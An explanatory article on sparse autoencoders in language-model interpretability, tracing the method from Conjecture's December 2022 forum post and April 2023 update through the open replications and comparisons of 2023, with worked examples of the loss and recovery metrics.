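# Sparse autoencoders for interpreting language models: from forum reports to conference papers

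## What a sparse autoencoder does, and where the work on it was published

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that takes the internal numbers of a larger network, such as a language model, and rewrites them as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as Korean text or a closing parenthesis. People in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into understandable parts, took up the method after December 2022, when Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) of the company Conjecture posted *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* on an internet forum. Independent researchers continued the work in further posts and then in a paper at a machine learning conference in 2024. The AI company Anthropic studied the same method in parallel and published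 its results on a website of its own.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, each layer represents the token "cat" in "the cat sat" with a different set of 512 numbers.

Nearly all language models are transformers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe a transformer as a running sum. Each token starts as a vector, and every layer reads from that vector and adds its output back. The sum is called the residual stream. Attention layers move information between tokens, so in "the cat sat", the vector for "sat" can come to include information about the cat. MLP layers work on one token at a time and consist of neurons, each of which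 takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function. A neuron might output a large number on digits and zero on everything else. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a fifty-layer model, the preceding MLP layers contain a hundred times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The stream's coordinates are also arbitrary, since one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behavior. Reading the stream number by number is therefore unlikely to help in interpreting the model.

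Reading an MLP layer neuron by neuron sometimes works, but *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives examples where it does not. One neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so an analyst who sees that it is active learns very little about what the model has detected. Neurons like these are called polysemantic, while a neuron that responds to a single thing is called monosemantic.

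The usual explanation is superposition. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that a model represents, usually as a direction in activation space. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model uses these overlapping directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. This causes interference, because one active feature looks like slight activity in the features whose directions overlap with it. Interference stays low if features are rare. For example, a passage of Korean is seldom also an HTTP request, so the two can share neurons without much confusion.

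Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this happens in a network small enough to check. They made up data with five features of unequal importance and trained the network to compress them into two dimensions and then restore all five. The output passed through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When every feature was always present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never kept more features than they had dimensions. In a harder version, 40 neurons learned to approximate the absolute values of 100 features, and at the highest sparsity every neuron was polysemantic.

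These results come from toy models, and Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They also declined to settle what a feature is. Their working definition was a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This definition is hard to check because it refers to a larger model than the one being studied.

### Three strategies against superposition

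Anthropic's interest was mainly in safety. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they might be able to show that it lacks certain mechanisms, such as deliberate deception. Superposition makes such a list hard to produce, and Elhage and colleagues set out three strategies for dealing with it.

One approach was to train models without superposition. In the toy models, penalising hidden activity is enough to prevent it, but the model then performs worse. This drop in performance could be large in a language model, which stores information about many people and things that turn up less than once in a million tokens. Architectures that run only part of the network on each token looked like a possible way to reduce the drop. Bricken and colleagues report that Anthropic tried to train models without superposition but gave up, because training can favour polysemantic neurons even when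 there is no superposition. Suppose a model has a single neuron, either on or off, and must predict the next token in four equally common situations, each with a different correct answer. If the neuron fires in only one of them, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The second loss is lower, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

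Another strategy was to leave the model unchanged and work out afterwards which directions it uses. This is dictionary learning, an old problem in neuroscience and computer science. The aim is to find a set of directions, called the dictionary, such that each data vector is a sum of only a few of them. In matrix form, one stacks the activations as the rows of H and looks for a factorisation H ≈ AB, where the rows of B are the directions and most entries of A are zero. The model keeps its full performance, but nobody knows in advance how many directions to look for, and the matrices are very large. For a large model, Elhage and colleagues imagined a matrix of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, with a factorisation perhaps a thousand times larger.

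The remaining strategy combined the two by reducing superposition slightly during training, where this barely hurts the model's performance, and then running dictionary learning on the resulting model, which is easier to decode.

### The autoencoder and a worked example

A sparse autoencoder does dictionary learning with one hidden layer. From an activation x, the encoder computes

c = ReLU(Wx + b)

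and the decoder computes

x̂ = Dc = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …

where d₁, d₂ and so on, the columns of D, are the directions in the dictionary. Each entry of c belongs to one hidden unit, or latent. (Whether a latent matches a feature of the model is an open question, so the two words are worth keeping apart.) Training adjusts W, b and D over millions of activations to make this loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

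Each row of W measures how far x points in one direction. The bias b sets a threshold, and the ReLU sets every value below it to zero, so a latent is either off or on by some positive amount. The decoder adds up the directions of the latents that are on. The squared error keeps that sum close to x, but it is not enough on its own. A hidden layer twice as wide as the input can rebuild any x perfectly without explaining anything, by using one latent for the positive part of each coordinate and another for the negative part. The loss therefore also includes the L1 norm ‖c‖₁, the sum of the latents' activations, which penalizes all activity. The coefficient α sets the strength of the penalty.

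In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) fix the length of every direction at one. Otherwise the network could halve the penalty by halving its activations and doubling the length of its directions. They also tie the weights, making D the transpose of W, on the view that the same direction should detect a feature and represent it. This view is open to doubt, because when the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda let the two directions differ, he found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between them, where 1 would mean the same direction (reported in a comment printed with the paper of Bricken and colleagues).

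Three latents in a plane are enough to show the mechanism. Their directions f₁, f₂ and f₃ are unit vectors at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, so the dot product of any two is −½. The weights are tied, there is no bias, and α = 0.1.

| Input x | Readings Wx | Latents c | Reconstruction | Squared error | α‖c‖₁ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3f₁ | 3, −1.5, −1.5 | 3, 0, 0 | 3f₁ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| f₁ + f₂ | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | ½(f₁ + f₂) | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

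When the input is 3f₁, the latents for the other two features each receive −1.5 from interference. The ReLU sets these values to zero, so the reconstruction is exact. When the input is f₁ + f₂, the latents for f₁ and f₂ each receive 1 from their own feature and −½ from the other. Each therefore has a value of ½, and the reconstruction is half the size of the input.

A point's two coordinates do not in general determine its three coefficients. Because f₁ + f₂ + f₃ = 0, adding the same amount t to all three coefficients does not move the point, so 3f₁ is also 4f₁ + f₂ + f₃. Sparsity selects one of these descriptions. Among the non-negative ones, (3 + t, t, t), the L1 norm is 3 + 3t, which is smallest at t = 0, where only one latent is on. Sparsity also makes it possible to learn the directions. If the features occur one at a time, the activations lie along three spokes, and only a dictionary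 with a direction along each spoke can rebuild every point from one latent. If all three features were always active in varying amounts, the points would fill a patch around the centre and the spokes would be hard to make out.

The encoder causes the problem with f₁ + f₂, since the input still contains the information needed to recover both features. The input has only one sparsest non-negative description, and a slower method that searched for the best coefficients for each input would find 0.9 and 0.9, with a loss of 0.19. The L1 penalty lowers each coefficient from 1 to 0.9, an effect later called shrinkage. Bricken and colleagues still prefer the weaker encoder because it can handle billions of activations and resembles the model's own MLP layers, whereas a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

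With more directions in the same plane, some of the interference becomes positive. If five directions are 72 degrees apart, a unit input along one of them gives each neighbour a reading of 0.31, which the ReLU lets through. A bias of about −0.31 removes it but lowers the true reading to 0.69. Higher-dimensional spaces have room for many more directions. By a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements, the number of dimensions needed is roughly k log(n/k), up to a constant factor, for n possible features of which at most k are active. With ten features active at a time, that expression comes to about 69 for 10,000 features and about 92 for 100,000, so the number of dimensions needed depends mainly on how many features are active together.

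### Forums, lab threads and conferences

Work on these dictionaries reached readers through three kinds of venue, which differ mostly in who looks for mistakes and when.

LessWrong is an open web forum. The Alignment Forum, which the same team launched in 2018, shares its database and shows a narrower selection. No referee reads a post before it goes up. In *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* (2021), the team counted immediate publication as an advantage over journals and used "peer review", in quotation marks, for readers' ratings. At the time, 50 to 100 members could post on the Alignment Forum without review. Anyone else's post appears on LessWrong at once, and the Alignment Forum promises to decide within three days whether to take it too. This restriction is deliberate. In the discussion *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, someone who had helped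 to set up the site recalled that researchers almost unanimously did not want to join an open one. Votes show that readers liked a post, but it is checked more rigorously when a reader repeats the work. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, for example, rebuilt the toy-data part of the December 2022 post and shared the new code because the original was proprietary. Such replication is optional, and many posts never receive it. Posts are also cited inconsistently. Cunningham and colleagues cite the December 2022 post by its web address and date it 2023, while the interpretability company Goodfire, in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, lists it under Sharkey alone, with the year 2022.

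A lab thread is a series of articles that a company publishes on its own site. Anthropic's, the Transformer Circuits Thread, began in December 2021, a few months after the online journal Distill stopped taking new work. Distill's farewell essay (2021), which Chris Olah helped to draft before he worked on *Toy Models of Superposition*, argued that most papers do better without a journal, because colleagues asked for comments answer faster and more usefully than referees. On a lab thread, the lab decides when an article is ready and whom to ask. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced core results of *Toy Models* from an early draft with their own code, which is much more than referees usually do, and Elhage and colleagues printed their comments under the paper. But Anthropic had picked them from people it had already discussed the results with, and no editor could have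 turned the paper down. The site supplies a ready-made citation with the thread's name in place of a journal's, so a lab article looks like a journal article in a list of references. The site also carries rougher notes, which Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) asks readers to treat like "a colleague sharing some thoughts or preliminary experiments".

At a conference such as ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, the organisers choose the reviewers. Reviewers and authors don't know each other's names, and an area chair weighs the reviews and the authors' replies before the conference accepts or rejects the paper. ICLR publishes the reviews, so outsiders can read the objections. Reviewers seldom rerun experiments, however, and Distill doubted how many errors such review catches, though it granted that review makes rival groups engage with each other's criticism.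 The process takes months, and authors in this field usually post a preprint first. The sparse autoencoder paper was posted as a preprint in September 2023, appeared later that year as a workshop poster at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, and was published in the ICLR proceedings in 2024. The preprint listed Cunningham first, but the proceedings version is cited as Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024). "Cunningham et al. 2023" and "Huben et al. 2024" are the same paper, which a reader following citations can easily count twice.

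## The interim report of December 2022

A dictionary learned from a real language model can't be checked against the right answer, because nobody knows which features the model uses. In mid-December 2022, three months after *Toy Models of Superposition*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge therefore started with artificial data whose features they had chosen themselves. A plain sparse autoencoder recovered those features. They then worked out three signs of success that don't require knowing the true features, and looked for these signs in a small language model. They published the results from the language model even though they found them confusing.

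### Toy data with a known answer

The toy data had 256 dimensions and 512 features, each a direction drawn at random. Every data point was a sum of about five of these directions on average, each multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1.

In real text, some features are much more common than others, and some tend to occur together. To imitate this, Sharkey and colleagues gave each feature its own probability of being active. They drew one sample from a 512-dimensional normal distribution with random correlations and converted each coordinate to its percentile, so that a 0 became 0.5 and a 1 became 0.84. They then multiplied these values by a factor that shrank exponentially along the list of features, and rescaled the results so that five features would be active on average. A typical feature was active in about 1% of data points, but this rate varied widely between features.

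This procedure does less than intended because it correlates only the features' probabilities of being active. Once those are fixed, each feature switches on independently, so seeing one active gives no information about whether another is. A reader pointed this out and received the reply "That's correct."

The gap matters because features that occur together are hard for the method to separate, so the toy data of December 2022 was an easy version of the problem. If two perpendicular features always appear together, each at strength 1, the L1 penalty is 2 for two separate latents but √2, about 1.41, for a single latent pointing halfway between them. The single latent reconstructs the data just as well, so training favours the wrong direction. Similar trouble appeared later in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, where the autoencoders learned combinations of features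 instead of the true ones at every learning rate and penalty tried. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) includes correlation, hierarchy and very unequal frequencies in a much larger artificial test.

### The autoencoder and the measure of recovery

The autoencoder had the form described earlier, with separate weights for the encoder and decoder, and decoder directions of length one. The loss was the same, except that Sharkey and colleagues divided the squared error by the number of dimensions and the L1 penalty by the number of latents, J.

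To measure success, Sharkey and colleagues compared the learned directions D with the true directions F using the mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS:

MMCS(D, F) = (1/G) Σ_g max_j cos(D_j, F_g)

One takes the cosine of the angle between each of the G true directions and the learned direction closest to it, then averages the G cosines. Each true direction has to be matched to its closest learned direction because an autoencoder can learn the right directions in any order.

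For example, if a plane has two true features, at 0 and 90 degrees, and the dictionary has directions at 0 and 60 degrees, the best matches have cosines of 1 and 0.87, and the MMCS is 0.93. Adding a third direction at 200 degrees would not change the score, and neither would adding ten copies of the first. MMCS therefore measures whether the dictionary contains the true features, but not what else it contains. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledged that it does not detect redundant copies and said they would look for a better metric.

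Even a useless dictionary of 512 random directions in 256 dimensions would have an MMCS of about 0.19, because with so many directions, one usually lies a little closer than a right angle to any given feature. Middling scores are also ambiguous. An MMCS of 0.7 could mean that every match is about 45 degrees off, or that the dictionary contains nearly two thirds of the features exactly and misses the rest. Some readers asked to see the whole distribution of similarities for this reason.

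### What the toy experiments found

With 512 latents, one for each true feature, the autoencoder recovered the true directions when the penalty coefficient α was about 0.03 to 0.3. Reconstruction error alone was not enough to identify this range, because the autoencoder also reconstructed the data well from the wrong directions when the penalty was too weak.

Sharkey and colleagues had feared that roughly this would happen in general. They knew of a textbook proof that minimizing the L1 norm can recover sparse combinations, but they and a couple of other researchers they had asked still thought it plausible that the method would score well on its own loss and fail to find the features. The post's main finding was that no elaborate algorithm was needed, at least on data like this.

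Dictionaries with one to eight times the true number of features recovered nearly all of them, and the MMCS declined only slowly as the dictionary grew. This helps with real models, where the number of features is unknown, because one can choose a dictionary that is too large and lose little except computing time. However, larger dictionaries needed a larger α, at least partly because the loss divides the penalty by J, a choice Sharkey later called a mistake. A search therefore has to vary dictionary size and α together.

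They also tried adding noise to the autoencoder's input, which was known to encourage sparse activity. This recovered the features too, usually with a very slightly lower MMCS. But the noise level needed finer tuning than the penalty did, so they didn't use noise in the other experiments.

### Three signs for when the answer is unknown

On a real model there is no F to compare with, so MMCS cannot be computed in its original form. Sharkey and colleagues looked for quantities that they could measure without F and that changed in the toy data at about the right settings. They wanted more than one, so that if some property of real data made one unreliable, the others might still work.

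A latent is dead if no input activates it any more. The ReLU then passes no gradient back to it, so it stays dead. Every latent is useful while the dictionary has fewer latents than there are features. Beyond that number, the extra latents either duplicate others or do nothing, and the penalty tends to switch off all but the most accurate copy. In the toy data, almost no latents died until the dictionary was larger than the true number of features. The largest dictionary with the strongest penalty that still had no dead latents fell inside the range where recovery was best. So one could estimate the number of features by enlarging the dictionary until latents begin to die.

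As α increased, the reconstruction error stayed roughly level for a while and then jumped. The L1 term also levelled off before dropping to zero, when no latents were active. Sharkey and colleagues called this levelling "loss stickiness", and the MMCS was high where the two level stretches overlapped. They reasoned that a dictionary with the right directions can describe each data point with few latents, so a push towards sparsity barely reduces accuracy until it begins to switch off latents that are needed. If the dictionary is too small, any sparsity hurts the reconstruction and there is no level stretch. To see the effect across both α and dictionary size, they took logarithms of the two losses, put them on a common scale and plotted the sum. The plot was hard to read. One reader called it "cursed", and the person replying agreed that it would be better to look at each loss separately.

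**Agreement with larger dictionaries.** There are many ways for a dictionary to be wrong but only one way for it to be right, so two dictionaries that agree are probably both right. This sign uses MMCS again, with the smaller dictionary in place of F. The argument goes through four cases:

- Two dictionaries of the right size, trained from different random starts, should both find the true directions and match almost perfectly.
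- A dictionary that is too small should learn mixtures of features, or only the most common ones, and match a larger dictionary less well.
- If the smaller dictionary is the right size and the other is too large, the match should still be good, because the comparison ignores the larger one's extra directions.
- If both are too large, the smaller one has dead latents of its own. These point in arbitrary directions, find no good match and pull the average down.

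Agreement should therefore peak when the smaller dictionary is the right size, and Sharkey and colleagues reported that it did in the toy data. A reader who examined the plot in June 2023 disagreed, placing the peak at a dictionary half the true size. The reader guessed that small dictionaries learn the most common features properly instead of learning mixtures, and that they match larger dictionaries because those contain the same features. If so, high agreement is evidence that the directions are reproducible, but it cannot show that the dictionary is complete.

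All three signs are also open to the concern that the method might find features regardless of the data. Another reader suggested checking this by running it on data that plainly has few features, such as random points in a square. Sharkey and colleagues had not done this and replied that they would be curious to see the results.

### The six-layer language model

For the real test they trained a language model of their own on Wikipedia text. It had six layers, 31 million parameters, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and 1,024 neurons in each MLP layer. They trained autoencoders on the MLP activations with many combinations of penalty and dictionary size, and drew the same three plots as before. If the toy data was a good stand-in for a language model, the plots should have looked alike. In the second layer, which was roughly representative of the others, they did not:

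| Sign | Toy data | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Dead latents | Appear when the dictionary is larger than the number of features | None, even in the largest dictionaries |
| Flat regions of the loss | Peaks in the combined plot at suitable penalties | A flat region over a wide range of penalties, but no clear peak |
| Agreement with larger dictionaries | High around the right settings | Low throughout, with a faint band of higher values that may continue past the largest dictionary |

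The low agreement is the most worrying of these results because it means that dictionaries of different sizes had learned largely different directions, and at most one of them could have been the correct list. An Anthropic researcher whose team was working on similar methods commented that they had also seen clear bends in the loss on artificial data but none on real data.

The post's best-remembered number is its estimate of how many features the language model has, which was based on the absence of dead latents. In the toy data, latents start to die when the dictionary has more latents than the data has features. In the language model, none had died in dictionaries of over 100,000 latents. If the same rule holds, the model has more than 100,000 features, or at least 390 for every dimension of its residual stream. Sharkey and colleagues noted that 256 dimensions have room for that many nearly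 perpendicular directions. The number might not be surprising, given that the model's vocabulary alone had about 50,000 tokens. But they also asked readers to take the plot "with a very heavy pinch of salt" and called the evidence very weak and tentative.

The inference was weak because it depends on the autoencoders having finished training. Spare latents take time to die, so an undertrained autoencoder has few dead latents however many features there are. Noise in the activations could have the same effect by giving spare latents something to fit. Sharkey and colleagues raised both possibilities. They also reported that some latents died in the model's first layer in dictionaries of around 10,000 latents, but that larger dictionaries did not clearly show the same thing. They could not explain this and suspected that the larger dictionaries needed more training.

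The interim report listed several other reasons why the language model might differ from the toy data. The toy data had only two features per dimension, and a real model might have many more. The toy features pointed in all directions, while MLP activations are mostly positive. A feature of a language model might also be a spread of similar directions rather than a single one, in which case there would be no exact list of directions to recover. Readers added that all the toy features had the same range of strengths, and that it might be more realistic to let a small network learn its own superposition than to construct it by hand. Most of these explanations can be tested by changing the toy data until its plots resemble those from the language model, which was the plan for the next stage.

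The estimate also raised concerns about compute. The autoencoders were already many times larger than the MLP layers they were meant to explain. If a large model had hundreds of features per dimension, extracting them might take more compute than training the model. That would be impractical for a safety team that wants to inspect a frontier model repeatedly during training. Sharkey and colleagues wrote that this made building models without superposition look "increasingly attractive" to them, a strategy Anthropic later gave up on.

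### The update of April 2023

On 30 April 2023 Sharkey posted *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* (2023), a link to ten slides titled *Minor sparse coding update*. Most of the work dated from January and February. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had made the language model far smaller instead of scaling up. It still had six layers, but its residual stream had 16 dimensions and each MLP layer had 64 neurons. They had also made the toy data harder, with eight features per dimension instead of two and feature frequencies that followed a power law.

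The toy plots and the language model plots now looked much more alike. They estimated, "very, very tentatively", that the third layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, or 32 to 64 per residual dimension. The earlier estimate was at least 390 per dimension. They suspected that severely undertrained autoencoders had caused the earlier mismatch. This is plausible, and it would also explain the missing dead latents. But they had changed the language model and the toy data at the same time, so it is unclear which change improved the match. A model with a 16-dimensional residual stream is also far smaller than anything people use.

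They gave up on loss stickiness, which the slides mark as "deprecated". When asked why, Sharkey gave practical reasons rather than a theoretical one. The old way of combining the two losses had been poor, and loss stickiness was the hardest of the three signs to use for telling full recovery from partial recovery.

Unlike the December post, the slides also showed what individual latents respond to. One was active on the period after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", another on commas after numbers, and another on the first 9 in dates like 1987. Extrapolating from a sample, Sharkey and colleagues estimated that roughly 600 latents had a single, easily named meaning. Of the 31 latents in the random sample printed in the slides, however, six are labelled "polysemantic", four of them with a question mark. One may be dead, and a few others respond to things with no obvious connection, such as the word "parking"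 and the token "Im". The labels were based on the examples that activated each latent most strongly, which can make a latent's meaning seem more consistent than it is.

The interim report also did not compare the 600 with anything. Some of the model's ordinary neurons, or some random directions, might have been just as easy to label. The next steps still included showing that the latents were better than either.

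### The argument over publishing rough work

Sharkey and colleagues published the December post openly unfinished because they wanted to spread the news that a simple autoencoder was enough, and to get early criticism. Publishing unfinished work was also company policy. About three weeks before, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) had concluded in *Conjecture*, a review of the firm's first eight months, that its researchers spent too long polishing their work, partly to impress funders and partly to avoid embarrassment. They called this "a bad policy" and said that the firm would now work in short cycles and publish "much more imperfect, sometimes even stupid, stuff more often". Another reason for publishing early was that many interpretability researchers seemed to have useful small experiments that they had never written up.

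Neel Nanda strongly agreed in a comment on Leahy and colleagues' review. He thought the field was full of results that would take a day to get and were worth a rough blog post. Academics have a reason not to write such posts, because their own work can be harder to publish if a rival finishes first. People outside academia mostly don't depend on publications for their careers, so they can share partial results with less risk. Another commenter, Alex Flint, was less sure about the pace. He said progress on alignment had so far come from people thinking about a problem for a long time, and asked how the company chose what to work on in a two-week sprint.

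The strongest criticism came in June 2023, when two anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture. They judged most of its public research to be low quality and thought that all of it combined would not meet the standard of a workshop paper. They also thought its bar for posting was too low, which made good work harder for readers to find and weakened standards in the field. Conjecture called the assessment a "hit piece", though it agreed that its research output had been weak. By then many of its interpretability researchers, including the three who wrote the sparse autoencoder post, had left after the company changed its research agenda.

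The critics based their argument mainly on other work, including an essay on language models as simulators and a study of polytopes, regions of activation space that Conjecture had proposed as an alternative to neurons. They mentioned sparse autoencoders but did not assess them, though one reply did. Its writer knew several independent researchers who had changed direction because of Conjecture's posts on sparse coding and a related method, and thought this was a good result for a few weeks of work by a few people. The critics said this improved their view of the company and asked what those researchers had produced, but in June 2023 there was little work to cite.

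In a later comment on the December post, after both Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues had published, Sharkey wrote that the post had probably gained the field "somewhere between 0.1 to 4 counterfactual months of progress". He also thought that two teams had been able to use the results in parallel, which in his view partly vindicated Conjecture's policy. The point about two teams is weaker for Anthropic, whose team was already working on similar methods when the post appeared, though his estimate is wide enough to allow for that.

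Some of the delay was avoidable. The post omitted the code to save time, and no public version of the code was available until the replication of June 2023. If the purpose of publishing early is to let others find mistakes and build on the work, leaving out the code loses much of the benefit.

Sharkey's main regrets were about the language model results. These were "underwhelming", probably because the autoencoders were undertrained, and he was sorry to have given a specific number of features. He had the impression that many people read too much into the figure of 100,000 despite all the qualifications, and thought it would have been better to leave it out, or to omit the language model results altogether. This is a more specific objection to rough publishing than the one the critics made. The toy result was easy to state, and others could check it. The feature count rested on an assumption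 described as doubtful in the post itself, but it was striking, and readers could repeat it without mentioning the doubts.

He expected sparse autoencoders to stay central to interpretability for the foreseeable future, and listed four problems the method had not solved. It finds directions that can be separated in the activations, but these may not be the ones the model uses, and they are probably too fine-grained. It does not explain how features interact to produce an output. It had not dealt satisfactorily with attention heads that do several unrelated things. The L1 penalty also causes shrinkage, which researchers had already seen in practice and discussed in private.

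## Open replications and the first comparisons with baselines, 2023

The December post and the April slides included neither code that other people could run nor evidence that latents are easier to interpret than directions chosen in some simpler way. A small group of independent researchers then supplied both. LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, an index of posts on the subject, dates their first replication to 2 June 2023 and their comparison with simpler methods to 17 July. The comparison favoured sparse autoencoders on MLP activations, but the main score showed no advantage for them on the residual stream. That result turned out to be due more to the score than to the autoencoders.

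### How the group worked

Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs Smith wrote the toy-data replication and its public code. Sharkey answered questions, and Pierre Peigné, who had worked on speeding up the autoencoders' training, supplied part of the code that generates the data. By June, Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and another researcher, Adam Shai, had also replicated the work, so the toy result no longer depended on one team's code.

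Robert Huben commented on drafts and ran some of the checks. The objection about agreement peaking at half the true dictionary size comes from his plain-language explanation of the December post, which he published on 16 June. Aidan Ewart, a mathematics undergraduate at the University of Bristol, also worked on the project but did not post about it separately that summer.

The group coordinated in a public thread on the Discord server of EleutherAI, an open research group that had trained the Pythia models, and invited readers of its posts to join. Cunningham did the July comparison as part of MATS, a training programme for people entering alignment research.

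The comparison required paying for many calls to a commercial language model. In mid-June Cunningham and Smith estimated that each query would cost about 20 cents and that they would need hundreds of latents for each method, and they publicly asked readers for a few thousand dollars. By July they had computing time from EleutherAI and GPT-4 credits from OpenAI. This kind of work soon became much cheaper. EleutherAI later estimated that explaining 1.5 million latents of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with its own pipeline, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods, a drop from about 13 cents per latent to less than a tenth of a cent.

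### A small transformer and an error in the loss

On 16 June Cunningham and Smith reported results from a real but tiny transformer. It had six layers, like Conjecture's April model, but was twice as wide, with a residual stream of 32 dimensions and 128 neurons in each MLP layer. They trained it in about nine hours on four consumer graphics cards. It was a poor model of English, with a loss of 5.13, which is equivalent to choosing each next token from about 170 equally likely ones.

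They trained autoencoders of many sizes on the second layer's MLP activations and compared each dictionary with larger ones. Average agreement was high for small dictionaries and lower for large ones, but the average alone does not show whether large dictionaries still find some reproducible directions. Cunningham and Smith also plotted the similarity of each latent to its closest match, as readers of the December post had wanted. The values fell into two groups, one close to 1 and the other between about 0.25 and 0.4, where Huben's simulation put the best matches between random vectors. A rough calculation supports his result. Cosines between random directions in 128 dimensions have a standard deviation of 1/√128, or about 0.09, and the best match among 4,096 such directions is typically about three and a half standard deviations above zero, or about 0.3.

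Most latents in a 512-latent dictionary had a nearly identical match in a larger dictionary, but most in a 2,048-latent dictionary did not, and many of the unmatched latents were never active. The 2,048-latent dictionary still had more close matches in total, so the number of reproducible directions grew even as average similarity fell.

The replication also explained an odd pattern in Conjecture's plots. These had the penalty coefficient α on one axis and the dictionary size J on the other, and the results ran across them in diagonal bands. Huben showed that each band followed a constant ratio of J to α. The cause was the division of the L1 term by J in the loss:

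L = (1/n)‖x − x̂‖² + (α/J)‖c‖₁

where n is the number of dimensions of x. The real strength of the penalty was therefore α/J. With 512 latents, α = 0.1 gives the same strength as α = 0.8 with 4,096. When Cunningham and Smith removed the division, the bands became vertical, and a single value of α worked across a broad range of dictionary sizes.

The error did not undermine the toy result, since some settings still recovered the true features, but it may have contributed to the December estimate of 100,000 features. At any α, the penalty was nearly 200 times weaker for a dictionary of 100,000 latents than for one of 512, and a weak penalty leaves more spare latents alive. Sharkey and colleagues had tried many values of α, so the error is unlikely to fully explain the lack of dead latents.

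Their explanation was that they had not trained the autoencoders for long enough. The new evidence for this was mixed. Agreement rose with further training, but so slowly that Cunningham and Smith could not tell whether the dictionaries would ever fully converge. The number of latents with a similarity above 0.9 grew more noticeably.

Cunningham and Smith found that, apart from two outliers, the learned directions were spread over the neurons as widely as random ones. This was unexpected, because if a model uses its neurons' nonlinearity to filter out interference, each feature should involve only a few neurons. They measured the spread with a diversity index, which gives the effective number of neurons that a direction involves. The index is 1 if all the weight is on one neuron and 128 if the weight is equal on all of them. Random directions averaged 82, latents without a close match 83,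 and those with a close match 85. Examining neurons one at a time could not have revealed the learned directions, but their spread also gave no independent evidence that the model treats them specially.

Many latents seemed to have clear themes. One was active on letters used as variables in equations. Cunningham and Smith wrote that they could not conclude anything from such examples until they had compared the latents with neurons and with directions found by other methods.

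### Smith's examination of individual latents

Smith moved to Pythia-70M, a model that other people used. In *Tentatively found 600 monosemantic features in a small LM*, posted on 5 July, he trained two dictionaries separately on the 2,048 neurons of one MLP layer and looked for latents that appeared in both.

He closely examined one that was active on dollar signs that open a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics, but not on those that close one. Smith sampled examples from each range of activation, not only the strongest. Nearly all were still LaTeX, though a very weak one came from "$ 100 billion tariff". He then tried to disprove the explanation. Adding the word "sold" sharply reduced the activation. He also put each token in the vocabulary in front of the phrase "for all $". Only 97 reduced the activation, and these tended to be about money. A test of single tokens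 without context did not fit the explanation, perhaps because the model rarely receives such input.

Smith also removed the latent's direction from the activations (ablation) and looked at the model's predictions. Only LaTeX tokens seemed to change, but some became more likely and others less. Smith then tried the logit lens, a common check that multiplies a direction by the model's output weights to see which tokens it makes more likely. It gave nothing meaningful for this latent or for the ten that matched best between the dictionaries, which Smith listed as a failure. The tests therefore gave much stronger evidence about when the latent is active than about what it does.

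He also checked whether the latent just matched a single neuron. About 60 neurons were unusually active on all ten of its strongest examples, though with other thresholds the count ranged from three to several hundred. For contrast, he looked at a dictionary that had apparently learned to copy the neurons, and found one neuron there that he could not interpret at all. This is an illustration rather than a fair comparison, because he chose the latent for being interesting, and Pythia-70M also has neurons that are easy to interpret.

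Smith had less evidence for the number 600 than for this case study. (The estimate of 600 in the April slides was for a different model.) He checked the 70 latents with the highest agreement, spending about two minutes on each. For the others, he relied on the argument that dictionaries which agree are probably right. Latents with low agreement did look more polysemantic, but most of them were dead, with fewer than ten activations in 500,000 tokens. In an update, he reported that dictionaries trained on more data contained meaningful latents that another dictionary had missed. A latent without a match may therefore be meaningful, so the method may have undercounted meaningful latents as well as overcounted them.

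His next post, *Really strong features found in residual stream*, was more enthusiastic and reported over 3,000 features in the residual stream of the same model. The examples came from a dictionary of about 2,000 latents, so the total must come from a larger dictionary or from several combined. Most of the latents responded to a single word or to a pair such as "not" and "'t". Others responded to German text, to the question format of the website Stack Exchange, and to people's last names.

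Ablation now had effects that made sense. Removing the direction for title case lowered the log-probability of " Of" by 4, making it about 55 times less likely. The logit lens also gave sensible results, such as "Jr", "Sr" and endings like "worth" for last names, and "alike" and "respectively" for a latent active on phrases of the form "X and Y". This last latent impressed one reader because the model must compute it from context rather than from a single word. Another thought it might only indicate that the previous token was "and", and that it had turned up early because "and" is so common. Smith mostly agreed, but noted that the word before "and" sometimes mattered too.

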